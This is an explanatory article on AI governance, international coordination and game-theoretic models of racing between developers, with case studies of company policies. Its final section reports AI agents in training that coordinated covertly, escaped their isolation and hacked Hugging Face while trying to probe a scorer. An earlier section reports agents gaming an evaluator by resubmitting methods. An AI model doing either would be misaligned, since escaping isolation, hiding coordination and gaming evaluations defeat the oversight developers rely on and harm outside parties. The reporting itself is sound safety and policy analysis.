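# AI Governance and International Coordination Alongside Technical Alignment

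## What alignment research leaves to governance

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and agreements that shape who builds and uses artificial intelligence, and under what conditions. It developed alongside AI alignment, the technical work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. Much of the work in both fields concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, distinguishes safety research, which deals with how engineers build AI, from governance research, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it.

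Some governance is ordinary national regulation. The international part depends on coordination, in which several actors each accept a limit or duty only if the others do too. For example, a company may be willing to hold back a model for three months of testing only if its competitors do the same.

In the narrow sense, an aligned system tries to do what its operator wants. It may still misunderstand an instruction or lack relevant facts, and the operator's goals need not be good. Some researchers use the term more broadly to include the question of which values a system ought to serve. The narrow sense makes the boundary with governance easier to see because it leaves that question outside alignment.

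### What one working method leaves open

Suppose a developer completely solves one alignment problem, its models' tendency to assert falsehoods when users pressure them. A new training method removes the behaviour, and the models pass every test that outsiders can think of. The method also adds two months to the release schedule.

A rival now has to decide whether to spend the same two months. If it doesn't, it reaches customers first, and few of them can tell the difference. Publishing the method does little to change this, because the rival's obstacle is the delay, not a lack of knowledge.

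Alignment research also leaves open who gives a model its instructions. A model that never deceives its operator is as useful to a security ministry compiling a list of dissidents as it is to a hospital. The first catastrophic risk on Dafoe's list is totalitarian rule made durable by lie detection, social manipulation and ubiquitous sensors, and reliable, obedient software would help such a government.

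If one AI developer uses an alignment method but a rival skips it and people are harmed, somebody has to respond. Dafoe describes the risks of advanced AI as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those responsible and that spill across borders and generations. A national regulator can fine a company at home but has little power over one abroad. The online chapter *International Governance* gives this as a main reason domestic rules fall short. It notes that no country has a monopoly on AI development and that a government has a motive to be lax if it expects others to be.

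### The price of safety and who pays it

Whether a rival adopts a safety method depends largely on the alignment tax, which is the time, money or capability that a developer gives up to make a system safe rather than merely capable. The Alignment Forum's entry on the term, by markovial and Dakara, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system.

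In a talk on 3 April 2020, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two kinds of response to the tax. The first is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Most alignment research does this. The second, where governance comes in, is to get developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them one at a time or by arranging the coordination that allows a group to accept it together.

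Two years before that talk, Dafoe had asked how the trade-off between safety and performance would shape politics. His answer depended on how steep that trade-off is and how much money or power a small lead in performance brings. He expected the world to manage without radical new institutions if both were low, and governance to become much harder if either was high. A five per cent loss of performance matters little in a market where the second-best product earns nearly as much as the best, but it can decide a contest in which the leader takes almost everything. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had built a formal model of such a race in 2013.

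Dafoe also grouped views on how much preventing catastrophe would cost, relative to the cost of developing the system. The easy view puts it at 1 to 10 per cent, the middle view at 10 to 100 per cent, and the hard view at more than 100 per cent. People who hold the middle view still disagree about the politics. Some expect companies to pay because no developer wants to build a system that fails. Others think accidents and lawsuits will persuade companies to pay, or that the world will muddle through as it has with nuclear weapons. The most pessimistic expect profit, rivalry and overconfidence to outweigh concern for safety.

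*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020), an essay on the field's theory of impact, describes technical safety work and governance work as sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. They are substitutes when progress in one lowers the burden on the other. Managing competition better gives developers more time for safety research, and easier safety leaves less for diplomacy to do. They are complements when, for example, a technical advance in verification (checking, without relying on trust, whether a party keeps an agreement) makes it possible to police a treaty that nobody could police before.

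### Many owners and many systems

Even an alignment tax of zero would not determine whose intentions a system serves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) approached this question by classifying delegation according to the number of people and AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution organised well enough to act like a person, hands a task to one AI system. Most technical research on catastrophic risk up to 2020 dealt with that case.

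Critch and Krueger doubt that this case would last. Once a powerful system exists, outsiders want a share in controlling it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never settled the question while success looked unlikely. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and other research groups that see what the system can do have strong reasons to build their own. Critch and Krueger therefore expect multi/multi delegation, with many stakeholders and many systems, soon after the first success. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

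A disaster need not be caused by any one misaligned system. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, for example, the automated trading programs of competing firms reacted to one another, and US share values fell by about a trillion dollars, by Dafoe's account, before automatic safety mechanisms stopped the slide. Most of those programs were presumably doing roughly what their owners had built them to do. Dafoe's 2020 essay uses the term "structural risk" for harms of this sort. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, and it is hard to name an engineer who could have prevented any of them by being more careful.

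The same essay uses the term "constitution design" for the problem of who controls an aligned system once it exists. A developer that builds a superintelligent system (one far beyond human ability) must somehow institutionalise control over it and share out what it produces. If the developer is a single company, its executives write the constitution by default.

### Technical work that serves governance

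Some governance research is technical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines a field of technical analysis and tools that support the governing of AI. It distinguishes this field from alignment by its purpose, which is not directly to make AI systems safer. In the example of the deceptive model, alignment research produces the training method, while technical governance would give an inspector a way to confirm that the model on sale is the one trained with that method.

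Reuel and colleagues describe three uses for such work. It can identify where intervention is needed, as when progress in video generation suggests that fakes will become more convincing. It can inform a choice between policies, such as registration and disclosure. It can also improve the options by supplying mechanisms that make a rule enforceable. They arrange the open problems in a grid, with capacities such as assessment, access, verification and security on one axis and the things they might be applied to on the other: data, compute (the processing used to train or run a model), models and deployment. The open problems in verifying compute, for instance, include confirming where a chip is and what kind of workload it is running.

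The 2025 edition of the paper by Reuel and colleagues keeps this boundary with alignment and still lists the problems as open. They call many of the tools hypothetical and do not claim that anyone can build them. They also say that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance, because some questions, such as how to include countries affected by AI in decisions about it, are mainly political.

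### Cheap alignment put to the test

One could conclude from the idea of an alignment tax that governance is needed only until research drives the tax towards zero. Developers would then adopt safe methods out of self-interest, and coordination would become largely unnecessary. In August 2026 an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lent this view some support.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how software agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because the user has disguised it). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small openly available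 model for about half an hour on one processor, and submitted the result to a separate evaluator.

For each test the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score. The evaluator took the geometric mean over three to five tests. A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With this rule, the experiment amounts to a small-scale measurement of lost performance, which is at least part of the alignment tax.

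For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the failures. The agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' cost advantage is clearer. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. A full search by five agents costs less than $1,000, excluding hardware.

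An early trial on a frontier model supported the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with some 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

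For failures that someone knows how to measure, the alignment tax looks low and is probably falling. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so rival developers have less excuse for not using the method. But the method needs a benchmark, and new or rare failures have none. They expect harder failures to appear only when systems work on their own for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive, and they warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. They checked for lost performance on three skills, and did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The automated researchers also needed monitoring, which caught rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 runs, mostly the resubmission of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A system that tried harder to evade the monitor might escape detection more often.

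A safety method that takes few resources also does not change Dafoe's second quantity, the value of a lead. If a small lead is very valuable, a developer may skip even an easy safety step, or skip the slower search for failures that nobody has yet described. The models in the experiment came from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and others, which fits Critch and Krueger's 2020 prediction that there would be many developers. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it with or without the safety method. Reuel and colleagues list how to make a model resist harmful modification at all as an open problem.

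The experiment also didn't address whose intentions count. One of the ten failures was compliance with harmful requests, and the people who wrote the benchmarks decided which requests were harmful. A government with its own model would make its own list. So low prices weaken the case for coordination on known, measurable failures, but leave it about as strong as before on the rest.

### Too early, or too late

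Other critics accept that governance matters but object to working on it now, and Dafoe himself supplies much of their argument. In 2020 he predicted that any attempt to plan international control of AI many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". He based this on nuclear history. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped physicists foresee the need for global control, but what happened in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few officials. Dafoe concluded that researchers should build up expertise and trust to be ready when a plan is needed. He attributed about 80 per cent of the value of governance research to building such expertise and trust, and the rest to the written answers.

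People who favor waiting can also point to cases where late action succeeded. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer and was signed in 1987, only 14 years after the scientific discovery. They contrast it with the First World War, in which generals had not yet worked out tactics for the machine gun and mustard gas. They do not predict which pattern AI will follow, and recommend preparing solutions before the world is unstable enough to need them. That seems right. The objection that planning is premature applies to detailed plans drawn up long before the technology arrives, but it is weaker in 2026, when AI systems already carry out some alignment research. The details of any agreement will still depend on events that nobody can plan for.

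The objection that governance concentrates power is harder to answer. *International Governance* describes non-proliferation policies, which would restrict advanced chips and models to actors judged responsible, and notes that they permit a strategy of backing chosen champions. Excluded countries see this as discrimination and may respond by catching up. When the United States restricted exports of satellite technology in the 1990s, its market share fell from 73 to 25 per cent in a decade while China built up its own industry. Monitoring tools pose a similar danger within countries. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware designed to reveal the training of very large models could also be used to spy on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

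Agreements in which every party accepts the same inspections partly address this objection, since no one is simply shut out. But whoever directs the inspectors and rules on what they find still holds power.

An opposing view is that alignment research cannot succeed in time unless development stops. This corresponds to the hard band in Dafoe's scheme, which he illustrates with Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison to building a rocket for a moon landing without ever having made a test launch. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that was among the early centres of technical alignment research. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of that research, which its leaders thought very unlikely to succeed soon enough, and its researchers have since drafted a treaty.

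A halt might matter even to someone less pessimistic than MIRI. Dafoe describes a middle position on which safety would be quite manageable with two years to work on a finished system and nearly impossible without them. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment methods make some progress, but they are weaker evidence against MIRI's worry, which concerns systems more capable than any yet tested and failures that may not appear until such systems exist. A halt also needs coordination more than any other policy does, because if one developer stops alone, another will mostly just take its place.

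### What a coordination scheme must settle

Any agreement among developers or states has to settle five matters, the first of which is who takes part. An agreement that omits a leading developer gives that developer an advantage and the others a reason to leave. *International Governance* recounts that James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, made this argument for inviting China to the 2023 AI safety summit. But each additional party brings interests that the agreement must accommodate, and countries that build no frontier models are still affected by them.

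The parties then need a rule precise enough for an inspector to check whether they have broken it. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague. One alternative is a capability threshold, a measured level of ability that triggers an agreed duty such as a test, a pause or a meeting. Another is a limit on compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a processor performs. Both need updating because tests become less useful as models improve, and more efficient training lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

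*International Governance* distinguishes three levels of verification: the individual model, the organisation that develops it, and the legal system that oversees the organisation. The closer inspectors get to the model, the more they learn about compliance, and the more commercial and military secrets they may see. Dafoe asked in 2018 whether someone could verify a system's objectives without exposing its capabilities.

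Evidence from inspections will sometimes be ambiguous, so the scheme must name a body to decide whether a party has broken the rules and specify how that body votes. If decisions must be unanimous, an accused member can block a finding against itself. Under majority voting, a powerful state may refuse to join because it could be outvoted, or it may join and ignore decisions it loses.

The last task is enforcement, or responding when a party breaks the agreement. Responses range from publicizing the violation to sanctions to force. One proposal in *International Governance* would certify whole jurisdictions as compliant and restrict market access for those that fall short. This penalty deters violations only if the other parties are willing to give up the trade they would lose too.

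## A model of the race between developers

The claim that competition makes developers neglect safety can be modeled mathematically, which shows how strong the pressure is and what would reduce it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report, and a journal published it in 2016.

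Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

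### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and one has a lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by going below s − lead. By going just below, it wins with a safety level, and so an expected payoff, of about s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Undercutting therefore pays when

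s − lead > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > lead/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it stops at

s = lead/e

or at 1 if lead/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The trailing team could win by dropping just below 0.2, but its expected payoff would be about 0.2, the same as from losing (half of 0.4). If the leader chose s = 0.6, the trailing team could win at just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. It would cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut in turn. With the same lead but enmity of 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. A lead of 0.5 with enmity of 0.5 eliminates the risk.

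Both teams may regret this result. At enmity 0.5, complete safety on both sides would give the leader 1 and the other team 0.5, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in equilibrium. But the trailing team would break a promise of complete safety if it could, because winning with a safety level just under 0.8 is worth more to it than 0.5. At enmity 1, it has no reason to make the promise, since it expects 0 either way. To get the promise, the leader would have to offer it a share of the winnings, which amounts to lowering enmity.

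### What an enforced minimum does

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but one is easy to add to their model. Suppose inspectors hold both teams to a minimum safety level m. The trailing team can now overtake only if the leader's safety exceeds m + lead. The leader can therefore choose the higher of lead/e and m + lead, again up to 1.

With a minimum safety level of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses 0.7, exceeding the minimum because it can use its lead to take more precautions. The risk falls to 30 per cent at both enmity 0.5 and enmity 1. At enmity 0.5, both teams also expect a higher payoff than before (0.7 for the leader and 0.35 for the trailing team), so both have a reason to accept inspection. A minimum of 0.2 or less would leave the risk at 60 per cent at that level of enmity, because the trailing team was already unwilling to go below 0.2.

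A rule that binds only the leader can be worse than no rule. If the leader must keep its safety level at 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the other team wins with a safety level just under 0.3, and the risk rises from 60 to 70 per cent. An agreement that leaves out a serious competitor can increase the risk in the same way.

### Teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

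The case without information has a short solution. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. Against this, it loses ε of safety in the one case in n, where n is the number of teams, in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at 1 if that is lower. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. At µ = 2, the formulas for the three cases give these risks of disaster:

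| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

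Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. At µ = 2, two teams that know nothing about either team's capability choose their precautions for an average race, and both choose complete safety. Learning that one is far ahead cannot make them safer, but learning that they are nearly level leads both to cut safety sharply. This is a weak argument for secrecy, because when µ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied states that are building a dangerous military technology. They found that disclosure makes states compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, and more if it reveals a narrow one.

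### Two games with different remedies

A much simpler model helps to show what kind of agreement could work. Two developers, A and B, each choose either to take care or to hurry. The tables below list A's payoff first, and the numbers are only illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by hurrying whatever the other does:

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
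| A hurries | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, hurrying while the other takes care is worth 2 instead of 4:

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A hurries | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not solve the problem, because a developer that is certain its rival will take care still gets 4 by hurrying and only 3 by taking care. The payoffs have to change. A certain penalty of more than 1 for hurrying would be enough, because taking care would then be better whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, a developer that expects its rival to take care prefers to do the same, so an agreement to take care needs no penalty to sustain it. But two developers that distrust each other can both keep hurrying and get only 1 each.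 They mainly need good evidence about what the other is doing.

People disagree about which game describes AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay published online in 2026, disputes the usual label and invites readers to enter their own probability of doom. If the payoff of 4 in the first table leaves out the risk of disaster, and hurrying carries more than a 25 per cent chance of losing everything, the expected value of that payoff drops below 3 and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Two developers with different estimates of the danger may therefore be playing different games against each other.

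### What moves developers from one game to the other

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for taking care. Let p be the probability that the other developer takes care. Let a be the payoff when both take care, b the payoff for taking care alone, c the payoff for hurrying alone, and d the payoff when both hurry. Taking care is rational if

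p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

They draw five factors from the model. High trust means a higher p. Shared upside raises a, so developers gain more from mutual care. Low exposure raises b, so a developer loses less if it alone is careful. Low advantage lowers c, the reward for exploiting a careful rival, and shared downside lowers d.

With the numbers in the first table, no value of p satisfies the condition. Lowering c from 4 to 2 gives the second table, where taking care is rational once p exceeds one half. Also raising b from 0 to 0.5 reduces the required trust to one third. To leave the prisoner's dilemma, developers therefore have to make joint care more rewarding or cheating less rewarding until a exceeds c, because trust and low exposure help only after that.

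Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety, much as m does in the race model. They are less sure about voluntary schemes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

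Repeated interaction can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, because a developer that cheats loses its rival's cooperation later. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would weaken this effect, since one early advantage might decide the outcome.

### When the prize or the danger differs

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead gives each of two countries a probability of winning that depends on their relative capability and on how uncertain the technology is. The country that loses a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W plays the same role as enmity. Each country chooses between a moratorium, with safety of 1, and racing, with safety of 0.85. Self-interest alone can favour the moratorium when coming second is nearly as good as coming first,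 because better odds of winning are then not worth the extra danger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, a catastrophe harms both sides no matter who causes it. Each player expects the same loss whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect its decision, and both race as if there were no danger, however large the danger is. The two models differ on whether one side's restraint makes a disaster less likely. It does if the other side responds by slowing down or taking more care. If the other side would release an equally dangerous system anyway, the side that holds back gives up the prize without reducing the risk.

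*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. Adding firms increases spending on speed and the risk of catastrophe, which agrees with most of the 2013 results. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

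In their model, if one firm alone credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too, whereas in the 2013 model a leader that does so is overtaken. This is probably because a slower firm in their model keeps some chance of winning and puts less pressure on the others. Limits on computing power and other resources have mixed effects. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of the money on safety work.

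The model also makes the doubtful assumption that a team knows exactly how much safety it gives up for a given gain in speed. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may underestimate the danger of its own system and cut safety more than it intends. Safety also depends on time as well as on how much care each team takes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. If companies replace their models twice as quickly, they can use each model for only half as long to prepare for the next. Automated alignment research of the kind that Anthropic tested in 2026 would lose time in the same way.

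### Races with many moves

In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race over repeated rounds. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step. An unsafe move advanced the player by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

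The two researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 and that attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a shared disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with frontier language models as players and found that they used more extreme strategies than people had.

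If developers also match each other's moves, the prospect of retaliation might restrain them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. Development creates the danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped, and they keep earning money from what they have built. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. When it is high, each wants to stop if the other does, as in the stag hunt. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expressed that preference in January 2026, when both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

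If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point. If detection is slow, or if each firm doubts that its rival will ever stop, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. Better monitoring does not always help at first. At moderate levels of trust, a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation, so neither firm wants to stop first.

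Their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), allows firms to change speed at any time between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, and disaster threatens only while the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate, λ, and compare it with two limits:

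| Disaster rate | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing (keeping level with safety knowledge) |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing; constant racing is no longer stable |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 and g rises to 0.75, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing is no longer stable. Alignment research can therefore make coordination easier as well as make systems safer. However, safety knowledge has to start close enough to the leader, because a leader that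 is already far ahead of it will keep racing. The model also keeps g fixed however fast the firms go, which is optimistic if racing slows safety research.

Between the two limits, both firms can keep to the safe speed without a regulator, under the threat that if either breaks away, both will race from then on. A firm that can hide its internal progress until deployment builds up a lead before its rival reacts, so pacing survives only if each firm notices a breach soon enough. This need for information runs against the 2013 result, which concerned a single race, where information shows a team only how close its rival is. In a repeated race, it also shows whether the rival has kept its word. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help firms notice breaches sooner.

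## Developers that tried to slow down together

Leading AI developers have made joint safety promises since 2023, but none required one company to slow down when another did. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Each company decided on its own what to stop and when to resume.

### Promises before 2026

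Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. It supports safety research and lets members compare practices and exchange information about threats. It does not require members to hold back models.

Sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below them. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

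Neither arrangement makes one company stop because of something another has found. Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme that would do so in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
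4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

If a company found that its new model could escape from a sealed test environment, its rivals would stop training similar models, even if their own had never tried to escape. The company that reported the problem would not fall behind, so it would have less reason to hide what it found.

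Alaga and Schuett described four ways developers could coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and follow its decisions, or be required by law to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but named competition law as a main obstacle.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched capability thresholds with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The company knew it probably could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic has since explained that it hoped the world would see the dangers by the time they were needed, and that governments would help. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks,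 according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, it said, the world could be less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The leading team in the 2013 race model has the same problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", in remarks that PC Gamer quoted.

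The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work.

The promise had been weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate in such cases.

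The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes the company's promises to delay depend on its competitors. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

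The promise to match careful competitors suits a stag hunt, but Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Neither promise commits Anthropic to wait if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation where the race model predicts the most danger. The April revision adds only that the company might pause in such cases anyway.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because of what Anthropic would have given up, whereas a report that admits high risk while defending deployment would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises, using Anthropic as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic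 would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would use a footnote to avoid keeping. The new policy also requires regular reports on risk, including the risk from some models used only inside the company, although Anthropic largely grades itself.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, when the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when agents in training runs, though supposed to work separately, began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through that service.

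An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. The managers who handled an outage of the same service in early July did not know how important it was, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown security flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July.

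The nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI's account supports this. Many agents already had the answer to their task but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it as well. No person had told them to attack another company, and some agents refused to take part.

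OpenAI already knew how to reduce the danger with monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the attack. The expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers, a rare figure for one part of the alignment tax.

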